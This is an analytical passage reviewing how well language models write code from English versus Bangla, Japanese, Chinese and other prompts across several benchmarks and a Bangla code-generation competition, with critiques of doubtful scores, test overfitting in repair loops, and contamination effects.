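| Model | mHumanEval, English | mHumanEval, Bangla | Gap | MBPP, English | MBPP, Bangla | Gap |
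|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 79 | 56 | 23 | 81 | 60 | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82 | 58 | 24 | 82 | 62 | 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 74 | 56 | 18 | 77 | 51 | 26 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 73 | 15 | 58 | 78 | 22 | 56 |
| Phi-4 | 79 | 10 | 69 | 82 | 9 | 73 |
| Pangea 7B | 61 | 10 | 51 | 64 | 9 | 55 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69 | 64 | 5 | 71 | 69 | 2 |
| TigerLLM 1B | 64 | 61 | 3 | 68 | 65 | 3 |
| TigerLLM 9B | 69 | 63 | 6 | 71 | 61 | 10 |

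TigerLLM is a family of general-purpose Bangla models from the same research group, trained on 100,000 Bangla instructions. The four models not shown are small Bangla models that program poorly even in English. They solved 20 to 47 percent of the English mHumanEval tasks and 2 to 10 percent of the Bangla ones.

The size of the gap depends mostly on the model. Phi-4 and GPT-3.5 both solved 79 percent of mHumanEval in English, but in Bangla GPT-3.5 kept 71 percent of its English score and Phi-4 only 13 percent. Gemma 3 kept 93 percent. English scores are therefore a poor guide for a Bangla speaker choosing a model. Among these nine models, Phi-4 shares first place on the English version of MBPP and last place on the Bangla version.

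Given the same Bangla prompts, Gemma 3 solved 64 and 69 percent of the tasks while Phi-4 solved about 10 percent, even though Phi-4 writes better code from English prompts. Bad translation therefore cannot explain the whole spread, just as it could not explain WizardCoder's failures on the worst prompts in mHumanEval. Most of Phi-4's failures must come from the model itself or from the way the researchers ran it.

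The smallest gaps could be due to chance. Gemma 3's 5-point gap on mHumanEval amounts to only 8 tasks. MBPP's 974 tasks are enough to reliably detect a gap of about 4 points, but Gemma 3 and TigerLLM 1B lost less than that there, while TigerLLM 9B lost 10 points. Raihan and colleagues single out TigerLLM as doing about equally well in both languages, but by their figures that description fits Gemma 3 better than TigerLLM 9B.

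### Doubtful settings

*TigerCoder* also reports pass@10 and pass@100. For GPT-3.5 on mHumanEval, pass@100 was 84 percent in English and 59 percent in Bangla, a slightly larger gap than with a single program. In Bangla, pass@10 was 56 percent, the same as pass@1. If both scores come from the same programs, nearly every task must have had either all of its programs pass or all of them fail. The programs for each task were probably almost identical, as they tend to be at a low temperature. The paper gives neither the temperature nor the number of programs per task, so it is hard to tell from these scores whether trying again would help a user or the model would keep failing the same Bangla tasks.

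Some of the model sizes are doubtful too. The results table lists Phi-4 with 7 billion parameters, but the paper's reference list gives it 14 billion. The paper also describes the closed models as similar in size to the open ones, but later describes TigerLLM as 10 to 100 times smaller than the closed models. The table is therefore weak evidence about how the gap changes with model size.

In English, Bong-LLaMA, one of the four small Bangla models, solved 31 percent of mHumanEval but only 4 percent of MBPP. The MBPP score looks like a failed run, because every other model's two English scores are within 5 points of each other.

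### The Bangla rows of mHumanEval

The appendix of *mHumanEval* contains scores for six models in each of 204 languages. These are the English and Bangla results that Raihan and colleagues list for Python:

| Model | English | Bangla | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 93.8 | 79.7 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4o | 91.0 | 79.2 | 11.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.0 | 54.1 | 22.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 90.2 | 56.5 | 33.7 |
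| WizardCoder | 80.0 | 9.0 | 71.0 |
| Aya | 65.0 | 52.3 | 12.7 |

The spread is as wide as in *TigerCoder*. GPT-3.5 is the only model in both papers, and its gap is 23 points in each. The earlier paper appears to have used machine-translated prompts for this test, while the later one describes its Bangla prompts as human translations, so the translation method seems to have mattered little for this model. However, the same group made both measurements, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a replication by another team would be.

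The appendix also has scores that the paper doesn't explain. If a model writes one program for each of 164 tasks, its score has to be a multiple of 1/164. Claude's Bangla score of 79.7 percent isn't, since 130 solved tasks give 79.3 percent and 131 give 79.9 percent. The scores may be averages over many runs, but the paper doesn't describe any averaging.

The results for other programming languages are strangely regular. Averaged over all 204 prompt languages, the six models' Python scores range from 9.8 to 73.9 percent, yet every model scores between 8.8 and 9.0 points lower in Java. One would expect weak and strong models to lose different amounts. Similarly, all six scores that *TigerCoder* lists for its own 9-billion-parameter code model are exactly 5 points lower in JavaScript than in Java. Such regular differences are unlikely in independent test runs. They don't show that the Python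 scores are wrong, but they are a good reason to look for confirmation from other researchers.

### Bangla scores from other teams

Teams in BLP-2025 Task 2, a competition on Bangla code generation, provided some of that confirmation. They tested several of the same models, or closely related ones, on Bangla prompts.

The competition's tasks are similar enough for a rough comparison. Raihan and colleagues' overview describes the data as a combination of mHumanEval and MBPP-Bangla, but nearly all of it seems to come from MBPP-Bangla. *Retriv at BLP-2025 Task 2* (Asib, Saha and Hoque, 2025) lists 74 training, 400 development and 500 test tasks, which add up to 974, the size of MBPP-Bangla. In *NALA_MAINZ at BLP-2025 Task 2* (2025), the winning team of Saadi, Alam and colleagues also matched 480 of the 500 test functions by name to functions in the English MBPP.

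A third team (Islam, Ataullha and Azad, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B and TigerLLM 1B in *PyBangla at BLP-2025 Task 2*. The table compares the teams' scores with the MBPP-Bangla scores in *TigerCoder*.

| Model | Score in *TigerCoder* | Score from another team | Help given by that team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 9 | 20, Asib and colleagues | Two solved examples and tests |
| Llama 3.2 11B (teams: Llama 3.1 8B) | 22 | 51, Asib and colleagues | Two solved examples and tests |
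| | | 39, Islam and colleagues | Tests |
| | | 77, Islam and colleagues | Solved examples and tests |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 53, Saadi and colleagues | A second try after a failed test |
| TigerLLM 1B | 65 | 11, Islam and colleagues | Tests |

Even with solved examples, Phi-4 was still the weakest of the six models that Asib and colleagues tested in Bangla. After they translated the prompts into English, it solved 74 percent of the tasks, so it could evidently write most of the programs.

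Llama's 56-point gap probably overstates what a user would lose if the prompt included tests. Llama 3.2 11B adds image input to Llama 3.1 8B and should handle text similarly, yet the other teams' scores are 17 to 55 points higher. Visible tests may account for much of this difference, since a single test raised GPT-OSS 120B's score by about 25 points in the study by Jalil and colleagues. Tests would help in English too, so these scores aren't enough to calculate the gap with tests. The 39 percent figure is also uncertain, because Islam and colleagues give it in their results table but write 77 percent in the text.

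Gemini's two scores differ by 9 points, which is more than chance would usually produce, but a difference in prompts could explain it. *TigerCoder* doesn't show its prompts, so it is unclear whether they included tests.

The results for TigerLLM are much harder to reconcile. *TigerCoder* reports scores of 61 to 65 percent in Bangla, but when Islam and colleagues tested the model, it solved only 11 percent of the tasks, even though they included the tests in the prompt, which should have raised its score. A fault in their prompt template or code extraction could be responsible, but other teams did not do well with TigerLLM either. Five of the 15 teams that published papers tried it, and four of them chose other models for their final systems. The fifth, Troopers, trained it further on its own correct programs and solved 32 percent of the final tasks, the lowest score among the 15. TigerLLM's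 small gap remains the least certain result in *TigerCoder* until an outside team reproduces the reported Bangla scores.

### The BLP-2025 competition

The competition asked teams to generate Python programs from Bangla instructions, using any models and methods they liked. It ran in two phases in August and September 2025.

| | Development phase | Final phase |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 4 weeks | 1 week |
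| Teams | 63 | 32 |
| Visible tests | All | One per task |
| Best score | 99 | 95 |
| Average score | 52 | 59 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 2 |

(The best development score is 99 percent in the organisers' summary, but their full leaderboard lists two teams at 100 percent.)

The average rose, even though teams could see fewer tests, because the participants changed. Among the 24 entries with matching names on the two leaderboards, the average fell from 76 to 66 percent. Many of the weakest development entries have no match in the final phase.

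Changes varied widely between teams. AdversaryAI's score rose from 60 to 85 percent, while Team Trinity's fell from 99 to 36 percent. The table shows six teams' methods and their scores on the organisers' leaderboards.

| Team | Main model | Method | Development | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NALA_MAINZ | GPT-5 | Writes a program, then repairs it using failed tests | 100 | 95 |
| Retriv | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Translates into English, uses a fine-tuned model, makes up to three repair attempts | 84 | 93 |
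| TeamB2B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Retrieves solved examples; one model writes and another reviews | 97 | 84 |
| JU_NLP | GPT-4.1 | Uses one detailed prompt that includes the visible tests | 84 | 77 |
| PyBangla | Qwen3-8B | Plans in Bangla, writes code, runs it and tries again | 94 | 72 |
| Troopers | TigerLLM | Fine-tunes the model on its own correct programs | 0 | 32 |

### How the winning system repaired its programs

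Saadi and colleagues used GPT-5 in two roles, first to write programs and then to debug them:

1. GPT-5, at low reasoning effort, reads the Bangla instruction with the names of the function and its inputs. It writes a program without seeing any tests.
2. A script runs the program on the available tests. If any test fails, the script reports the failure to GPT-5, which writes a second program.
3. If the second program fails too, the debugger takes over. This is GPT-5 at high reasoning effort. It receives the instruction, the failing program, the tests and the error messages, and it writes a corrected version.

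The team tried the same procedure with three other models. The table shows the percentage of final-phase tasks solved before and after debugging.

| Model | Before debugging | After debugging |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64.6 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.0 | 82.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.2 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.6 | 59.8 |

GPT-5 gained 31 points with the repair loop, but the debugger was also given the tests, which the first prompt had left out, and GPT-5 ran with more reasoning effort. Gemini gained only 7 points from the same procedure, so the choice of model mattered too. Raihan and colleagues found that systems with more components tended to score higher, and concluded that success depended largely on how sophisticated the pipeline was. But in the results above, an identical pipeline scored from 60 to 95 percent depending on the model.

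After consulting the organisers, Saadi and colleagues also gave the debugger more than the one visible test per task. They took the extra tests from the English MBPP for the 480 functions they had matched by name. With only the visible test, the system solved 86.0 percent of the 500 tasks, so the extra tests helped it solve 47 more. The extra tests came from the English originals of the same tasks, so they may have included many of the hidden tests.

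The team also had GPT-5 write five new tests per task from the Bangla instruction and the visible test. With these, the system solved 84.0 percent of tasks, slightly less than with the visible test alone. This may be because a model that misreads an instruction writes tests with the same mistake, and the debugger then changes the program to match them.

On the team's own computers, the final programs passed all the available tests for 99.2 percent of the tasks, but on the organisers' hidden tests they did so for 95.4 percent. About 19 programs therefore passed the available tests without fully solving the task. Saadi and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the debugger had fitted the programs too closely to the available tests.

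### PyBangla's drop from 94.0 to 71.6 percent

Islam and colleagues built a similar loop around Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model. The model writes a plan in Bangla, then a program with test assertions. The system runs the program and returns the output or error message to the model, which revises its work. This repeats until the program passes the available tests or the system reaches its attempt limit.

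Qwen3-8B solved 36 percent of the development tasks from a single prompt, 46 percent when the prompt included a few solved examples, and 94.0 percent with the full loop. In the final phase, Qwen3-8B with the full loop solved 71.6 percent.

In the development phase, the system was scored on the same tests it could see, so it could keep trying until it had a program that would count as correct. The organisers counted only the last program and called the result pass@1, but it was closer to pass@10 because the system had used the scoring tests to select from several attempts. In the final phase, the system stopped once a program passed one visible test, even if that program failed the hidden tests.

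For example, suppose a task asks for the largest number in a list and the visible test uses 3, 8 and 5. A program that starts with 0 and replaces it whenever it finds a larger number returns 8 and passes, so the loop stops. A hidden test with only negative numbers would show the program is wrong.

The two phases also used different tasks, so hidden tests may not explain the whole drop of 22 points. JU_NLP, which used a single prompt and no repair loop, fell by only 7 points on the leaderboard. TeamB2B did use a loop, and *BanglaForge* (2025) reports that the team's system scored 95.5 percent in development and 80.6 or 84.0 percent on the final tasks, depending on the model. Systems that retry until the tests pass seem particularly likely to look better in development than they are.

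Retriv did not have this problem. Asib and colleagues report that it scored 94 percent in development and 93.4 percent in the final phase, although the leaderboard lists an earlier development score of 84 percent. They had fine-tuned the model partly on the English MBPP, the source of nearly all the test tasks. They don't specify which part they used, so the model may have trained on solutions to some of those tasks.

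### Why the competition gives no gap

The competition didn't test the same systems on the same tasks in English, so its scores don't measure the gap between the two languages. The systems might solve every task in English, or they might fail many of the same ones. A final score of 95 percent therefore doesn't show that the gap has nearly closed, and an average of 59 percent doesn't show that using Bangla lowers scores by 41 percentage points.

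Many failures would probably occur in English as well. One of the solved examples in Asib and colleagues' prompt asks for a Python function that finds the first repeated character in a string. One of its tests uses a string in which no character repeats:

```python
assert first_repeated_char("abc") == "None"
```

The test expects the text `"None"`, but the Bangla instruction doesn't mention this case. Many programmers would return the value `None` instead of the text, and their program would fail. An English instruction with the same omission would cause the same error. This may be one reason GPT-5 solved only 64.6 percent of the tasks before it saw any tests.

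Scores also depend heavily on what a team adds to the model. When Saadi and colleagues withheld the tests, GPT-4.1 solved 58.0 percent of the final tasks. *JU_NLP at BLP-2025 Task 2* (Pal and Das, 2025) reports 78.6 percent for the same model with a single prompt that, according to the organisers, included the visible test, though the leaderboard lists the team at 77 percent. With the debugger and extra tests, the model solved 82.6 percent. These scores span 25 points, slightly more than GPT-3.5's gap between English and Bangla, although every prompt was in Bangla.

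Eight of the 15 teams that published papers used machine translation, so some of the models didn't have to read Bangla to write the program. Those teams' scores measure the translator and the programming model together. The translated prompts also can't replace the English originals, because they contain translation errors.

Subtracting a competition score from a published English score on MBPP would also be wrong, because the English score may come from a different selection of tasks, with more visible tests and no retries. To measure the gap for the winning system, someone would have to run it on the English originals of the same 500 tasks, with the same available tests, reasoning effort and number of repair attempts.

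### Models released in 2026

A search of preprints from 2026 found no Bangla coding scores for any model released that year. The most recent models with such scores, including GPT-5, were released in 2025, and GPT-5's Bangla scores have no matching English scores. *TigerCoder* and *mHumanEval* compare the two languages directly, but for older or smaller models.

Suitable tasks already exist. *Script Fragmentation and Format* (2025), a study of the gap between English and Bangla in open models, translated HumanEval and the 5,000 test problems of APPS, another coding benchmark, into Bangla. It released both translations but apparently did not score any models on them.

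Newer benchmarks cover other languages or related abilities. *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models on programming tasks written in ten languages, including Hindi but not Bangla. *BANGLAPLAN* (2026) covers Bangla with 1,000 planning problems set in Bangladesh, but the models had to write plans rather than programs. English prompts mainly reduced formatting errors and changed how often models declared a problem impossible, and they improved the plans themselves by only a few percentage points.

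Those results suggest that part of a measured gap can come from the form of the answer, which could also happen when a script has to extract code from a reply. The newest models may have a much smaller coding gap than the roughly 20 points measured for GPT-3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, since Claude Fable 5.2 keeps 99.2 percent of its English score in Bangla on the translated MMLU exam. We won't know whether their coding gap has shrunk as much until someone tests them on matching English and Bangla coding tasks.

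## Measured gaps in other languages and on harder tasks

The Bangla results come from short exercises, most of which ask for a single function. Research on other languages began with the same kind of exercise, and two studies from 2026 added programming contest problems and code from real projects. In both studies, some models did better with non-English prompts than with English ones.

### HumanEval in 23 languages and in 204

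In an early comparison across many languages, Peng and colleagues (2024) ran several models on the 80 tasks of HumanEval-XL and averaged the scores within each resource class. The table shows the percentage of Python tasks solved.

| Model | Class 5 | Class 4 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78.5 | 78.8 | 77.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.5 | 66.4 | 60.4 |
| CodeGen2 16B | 20.8 | 19.1 | 19.6 |

English is in class 5, but GPT-3.5 did best in class 4. GPT-4 averaged 0.9 points lower in class 3 than in class 5, a difference of less than one task out of 80. Peng and colleagues describe class 3 as consistently weaker, although CodeGen2 did slightly better there than in class 4. The gaps between individual languages were larger. GPT-4 solved 71.3 percent of the tasks in Greek and 81.3 percent in Vietnamese, a difference of eight tasks, but with a benchmark of this size, only gaps of about 13 points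 or more can be detected reliably.

The team also reports a correlation of 0.87 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 across resource levels and concludes that models of one family keep the same pattern of strengths as they grow. Correlating just the three class averages in the table gives the same figure, and three pairs of numbers are very weak evidence of a pattern.

Wang and colleagues compared only English and Chinese prompts, testing nine code models, including StarCoder, CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder, in Python, Java and C++. According to the summary by Tokumasu and colleagues, the models' scores depended on the prompt language, and instruction tuning (further training on requests paired with good answers) reduced the difference.

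The gaps in mHumanEval are much larger. These are averages of the scores that Raihan and colleagues list for each language, in percent:

| Model | Class 5 | Class 4 | Class 3 | Class 2 | Class 1 | Class 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 87 | 85 | 82 | 78 | 71 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 85 | 82 | 77 | 71 | 66 |
| Aya | 61 | 58 | 52 | 48 | 41 | 38 |
| GPT-3.5 | 74 | 62 | 51 | 40 | 31 | 18 |
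| DeepSeek-Coder | 87 | 86 | 52 | 41 | 4 | 2 |
| WizardCoder | 66 | 42 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o still solve about two thirds of the tasks in class 0. DeepSeek-Coder matches them in classes 5 and 4, but its scores fall sharply in the lower classes. It scores highest in Chinese, at 93.3 percent, compared with 90.2 percent in English.

GPT-3.5 loses 2 points between class 5 and class 3 languages on HumanEval-XL but 22 on mHumanEval, although both benchmarks consist of translated HumanEval tasks. HumanEval-XL's translation filter probably left out many of the prompts that models misread. The two teams may also have used different versions of GPT-3.5, and the benchmarks' classes contain different languages.

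Some of the scores in mHumanEval are also hard to believe. DeepSeek-Coder solved 93 percent of the tasks in Simplified Chinese but only 2.3 percent in Traditional Chinese, although these are two ways of writing the same language. The Traditional Chinese prompts were usable, since Aya solved 38.5 percent of them.

GPT-3.5's scores follow the class labels suspiciously closely. It solved between 27 and 35 percent of the tasks in each of the 98 class 1 languages. Within that class, it scored 31.1 percent in Norwegian Bokmål, the more common written form of Norwegian, and 35.0 percent in Buginese, a regional language of Indonesia with far less text online. It scored 50.4 percent in Danish, which is very similar to Bokmål but belongs to class 3. The ranking of the models is plausible, because models trained on many languages lose less. Another team needs to confirm how steep the decline is, especially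 for DeepSeek-Coder.

### Functions from real projects

CoderEval's tasks are harder than HumanEval's. The models Afrin and colleagues tested had no access to the surrounding project code, which may be one reason scores were low even in English. The table shows the percentage of programs that passed, over ten runs of 230 tasks in each programming language.

| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Spanish | Italian |
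|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, Python | 23.4 | 30.0 | 22.4 | 24.1 | 23.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3, Python | 26.9 | 30.0 | 26.0 | 24.1 | 25.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Python | 25.1 | 31.0 | 25.3 | 24.5 | 25.2 |
| GPT-4o mini, Java | 32.8 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 32.3 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3, Java | 26.4 | 26.8 | 25.7 | 26.8 | 28.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Java | 37.1 | 32.3 | 17.9 | 35.0 | 37.3 |

All three models wrote better Python from Chinese prompts than from English ones. The advantage was largest for GPT-4o mini, at about 15 of the 230 tasks, and that result is also the least likely to be due to chance.

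The agreement between the three models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all received the same Chinese prompts. If the translator made some vague descriptions clearer, all three would benefit. The Java results don't support a general advantage for Chinese prompts. DeepSeek-V3 did about equally well with English and Chinese prompts, GPT-4o mini did slightly worse with Chinese, and Claude did 5 points worse.

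Afrin and colleagues show one Python task on which the prompts led to different results. The function has to return all subclasses of a given class, including indirect ones. A small example shows the difficulty:

```python
class A: pass
class B(A): pass
class C(A): pass
class D(B, C): pass
```

`D` descends from `A` through both `B` and `C`, so a program that starts at `A` and adds every subclass it reaches to a list will record `D` twice. The program from the English prompt used a list and failed, while the one from the Chinese prompt used a set, which keeps one copy of each item, and passed. Afrin and colleagues consider such differences in approach a main cause of the gaps, but they support this with a handful of examples and do not report how often two runs of the same English prompt also differ in approach.

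Another of their examples shows that two programs can differ without either being better. The task is to check whether a folder follows a storage standard. The program from the English prompt looks for the required files and subfolders. The program from the Chinese prompt looks for the files and checks the contents of one of them, but ignores the subfolders.

### Claude's drop with Hindi prompts in Java

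Claude scored 19 points lower in Java with Hindi prompts than with English ones, partly because some of its programs did not compile. This is by far the largest gap in the study. In Python, Claude did equally well with Hindi and English prompts. The other two models' scores with Hindi prompts stayed within 1 point of their English scores in both Python and Java.

The problem seems to arise only when Claude writes Java from a Hindi description, since a general weakness in Hindi would probably have lowered its Python score too. Some of the failures may come from the extra English instruction telling Claude to put each method inside a class, and a clearer instruction might prevent them.

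### Whole classes

Afrin and colleagues repeated the comparison on ClassEval, whose 100 Python classes contain 410 methods. They inserted each generated method into the original class and ran the tests for that method. A class counts as passed only if all its methods pass, so one misread description can make the whole class fail. The table shows the percentage of classes passed.

| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Spanish | Italian |
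|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 37.0 | 36.0 | 38.0 | 34.0 | 33.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.0 | 45.0 | 39.0 | 36.0 | 38.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.8 | 11.3 | 10.2 | 10.3 | 8.3 |

The Chinese advantage did not return, except possibly for DeepSeek-V3, whose lead of four classes could easily be chance. English was Claude's best language.

Claude wrote only about a third as many passing classes here as the other two models, even from English prompts, though it had matched them on single Python functions. It may have written its methods in a form that the test script did not handle well. If so, the differences between its scores across languages could partly reflect how often this happened in each language.

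Afrin and colleagues advise teachers that they can use descriptions in their own language without fearing a significant drop in quality. This advice is reasonable for Spanish and Italian, where most differences were small. It is too broad as a general rule because Claude's results with Hindi don't support it and the study covers only languages with plenty of training data. The team names Bangla, Swahili and Yoruba as languages to test next.

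### Contest problems in English, Japanese and Chinese

In 2024, Koyanagi and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot on AtCoder problems and found that it did best in Japanese. Tokumasu, Koyanagi and others extended that work to more models and more types of task, using the same 756 problems, 189 at each of four levels from A (easiest) to D.

To test Copilot, the team pasted each problem into a file as a comment, added the Python keyword `def` and took the first suggestion. On level A, Copilot solved 47.6 percent of the problems in Japanese, 34.9 percent in Chinese and 30.7 percent in English. On level D, it solved 7 to 9 percent in every language.

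The table shows the other models' scores, averaged over the four levels. The team tested C++ as well as Python, but only on AtCoder.

| Model | Python: English | Japanese | Chinese | C++: English | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.5 | 76.3 | 75.1 | 71.2 | 74.7 | 71.2 |
| o3-mini | 74.5 | 82.4 | 76.5 | 85.7 | 83.4 | 86.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.0 | 80.5 | 81.1 | 86.8 | 86.4 | 87.1 |
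| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.4 | 23.7 | 27.2 | 27.0 | 25.7 | 25.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 52.9 | 37.6 | 48.9 | 43.3 | 40.1 | 41.7 |

(A sixth model, the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, solved less than 3 percent of the Python problems in any language.)

In Python, the smaller models clearly do better with English prompts, while the larger ones do about as well or better with prompts in another language. Tokumasu and colleagues describe this as a difference between open and closed models. They tested three models of each kind on eight combinations of dataset and difficulty, giving 24 cases per group. English was best or tied for best in 20 cases for the open models and in 10 for the closed ones.

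Size and general ability may matter more than openness, though. All three open models in the study are small, and DeepSeek-V3.2, whose weights DeepSeek publishes, has results similar to those of the closed models. The team counts DeepSeek-V3.2 as closed because it used the model through DeepSeek's service.

### Gaps that change with the programming language

The large gaps between Japanese and English prompts in Python mostly disappear in C++, although Tokumasu and colleagues call the two sets of results broadly consistent. Qwen2.5-Coder 14B's solve rate was 15 points lower in Japanese than in English for Python problems, but only 3 points lower for C++. o3-mini's was 8 points higher in Japanese for Python and 2 points lower for C++.

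The problem descriptions are the same for Python and C++, so a model that misunderstands the Japanese text should do badly in C++ too. The length of the programs suggests another reason for Qwen's low score. On level D, its median Python program had 33 lines after English prompts, 29 after Chinese and 17 after Japanese. Llama's Python programs for the AtCoder problems were also much shorter after Japanese prompts.

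Many of these short programs may be incomplete. For example, a program could define a function correctly but never read the input or call the function. The C++ prompt asks for a `main` function that calls the solution, which would help prevent this fault. Confirming that the programs are incomplete would require checking the raw replies. Until then, the 4-point gap between English and Chinese is a better guide than the Japanese gaps to how much Qwen and Llama lose on these problems.

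By contrast, o3-mini's English score in Python looks too low. On level D problems, it solved 50.3 percent in English and 63.5 percent in Japanese with Python, but 72.5 and 73.0 percent with C++. If o3-mini understood Japanese better, it should have kept a clear advantage in C++. A problem with its Python programs, such as their format or running time, may have lowered the English score more.

### How difficulty affects the gap

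Harder problems do not always produce a larger gap in points. In Python, Qwen2.5-Coder 14B scored 11, 27, 18 and 6 points lower in Japanese than in English on levels A to D. It solved only 11.1 percent of the level D problems in English, so its score there could not fall by more than that. The relative loss grew steadily, with the model keeping 87, 65, 52 and 43 percent of its English score on the four levels. In Python, o3-mini scored higher in Japanese than in English, and the gap grew from 1 point on level A to 13 on level D.

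Tokumasu and colleagues report a median gap on AtCoder of 6.6 points between the best and worst language for the open models, and 2.7 points for the closed ones. The open models' median includes gaps of zero on levels C and D that arise because the smallest model solved nothing in any language.

### The same languages on LeetCode

On LeetCode, the closed models had a median gap of 15.6 points, much larger than on AtCoder. The team used 100 LeetCode problems and wrote 15 test cases for each with ChatGPT's help, checking them on the LeetCode website. Its scores correspond to the following numbers of solved problems:

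| Model | English | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78 | 74 | 77 |
| o3-mini | 79 | 64 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85 | 69 | 85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 29 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 70 | 63 | 70 |

(The Japanese percentages fit a total of 99 problems, so one medium problem seems to be missing. This could change the totals by at most one.)

Every model did worst in Japanese here, and English and Chinese were almost equal. For o3-mini, Japanese was the best language for Python on AtCoder and the worst on LeetCode, by 15 problems, so a general claim about how well it handles Japanese coding prompts would be misleading. AtCoder publishes its problems in Japanese and LeetCode does not, which may partly explain the difference.

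On BigCodeBench, every model did best in English except GPT-4o, whose runs there were probably faulty.

### Bulgarian, Finnish, Norwegian, Slovak and Thai

Tokumasu and colleagues also translated the AtCoder problems into five languages that they call low-resource because each has less than 1 percent as much web text as English. On the six-class scale, Finnish is in class 4, and Bulgarian, Slovak and Thai are in class 3 with Bangla. The table shows the percentage of level A problems solved in Python.

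| Model | English | Bulgarian | Finnish | Norwegian | Slovak | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.6 | 23.3 | 66.1 | 34.9 | 77.2 | 64.6 |
| o3-mini | 94.7 | 70.4 | 72.0 | 67.2 | 70.4 | 79.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 83.6 | 85.2 | 81.0 | 81.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.2 | 40.2 | 20.6 | 42.3 | 45.5 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 87.8 | 60.8 | 14.8 | 61.4 | 65.6 | 53.4 |

From the same Bulgarian prompts, GPT-4o solved 23.3 percent of the problems and DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 93.1 percent, so the translations must have contained enough information to solve nearly all of them. Weak Bulgarian probably doesn't explain GPT-4o's score either, because it solved 79.6 percent of mHumanEval tasks in Bulgarian and 73.3 percent in Norwegian Bokmål, the form of Norwegian that Tokumasu and colleagues used. The mHumanEval tasks differ from the AtCoder problems, but a fault in the AtCoder runs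 seems more likely than such a large difference in comprehension.

Tokumasu and colleagues suggest that Bulgarian may be harder because tokenizers split it into more pieces than Slovak or Finnish. This explanation does not fit the results for DeepSeek-V3.2, which did better in Bulgarian than in any of the other four languages. Across all four levels, it solved an average of 80.2 percent of the problems in Bulgarian and 80.0 percent in English.

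Another problem is that DeepL produced the translations and no native speaker checked them. When the team corrected DeepL's output for the main comparison, it found that DeepL sometimes left out parts of a text.

Japanese offers a rough check on how much translation quality matters. GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 93 to 96 percent of level A problems from AtCoder's own Japanese text, but only 71 to 74 percent from uncorrected DeepL translations of the English problems into Japanese. The models could read Japanese well, so the lower scores must come mainly from the translation.

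In the five added languages, o3-mini solved 67 to 79 percent of the tasks, about as many as with uncorrected Japanese. The amount of online text in each language may therefore have little to do with these losses. But DeepL may translate some of these languages better than it translates Japanese, so the comparison can't show whether this is true of any one language. Native speakers would have to correct the prompts first, as they did for Chinese.

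### Older models and missing project files

Most of the models in these studies are older than those now in use. Afrin and colleagues used GPT-4o mini from July 2024 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, and Tokumasu and colleagues used GPT-4o from May 2024 and o3-mini from January 2025. The newest model, DeepSeek-V3.2, was run between February and April 2026. Its average scores on AtCoder in English, Japanese and Chinese were within about 1 point of each other, but on LeetCode it solved 16 fewer problems in Japanese than in English.

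The tasks are also simpler than much of the work people now give to coding agents, models that read files, run commands and edit a project over many steps. CoderEval's functions come from real projects, but the models did not have access to those projects. Afrin and colleagues say their results do not show whether the gaps would shrink or grow if models had access to the surrounding code.

The gap could be smaller or larger for coding agents. An agent can read English function names, comments and error messages, which may make up for a misread sentence in the request. But if it misunderstands the goal and no test catches the mistake, it may change several files before the user notices.

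Tokumasu and colleagues cite a survey by Botto-Tobar and colleagues in which Spanish-speaking developers reported that AI coding tools handled non-English names and local naming conventions poorly in their code. Some developers trusted the tools less as a result and rejected their suggestions. A benchmark cannot measure this problem if it translates only the task description and keeps every function name in English.

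## Telling a language effect from benchmark exposure and score ceilings

Even with accurate translations and the same running conditions, a measured gap may not reflect how well a model reads the prompt. The model may have seen the English tasks during training, or the tasks may be so easy or so hard that it scores about the same in every language.

### How memory can inflate or hide a gap

Contamination, the presence of benchmark tasks or their solutions in a model's training data, can make the gap look too large or too small. If only the English description triggers a memorised solution, only the English score rises and the gap looks too large. But most translated benchmarks keep the function name unchanged, so the name can trigger the solution in any language and make the gap look too small.

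Suppose a model with no memory of a benchmark would solve 60 percent of the tasks in English and 45 percent in Bangla. Now suppose it has memorised the solutions to 20 percent of the tasks, and that those tasks are as hard as the rest.

| What the model recognises | English | Bangla | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| The English description | 68 | 45 | 23 |
| The function name | 68 | 56 | 12 |

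Suppose a model has memorised a share r of the tasks and would score E in English without memorisation. If it recognises the memorised tasks by their English descriptions, the gap grows by r · (1 − E). If it recognises them by name, which is the same in every language, the gap is multiplied by 1 − r.

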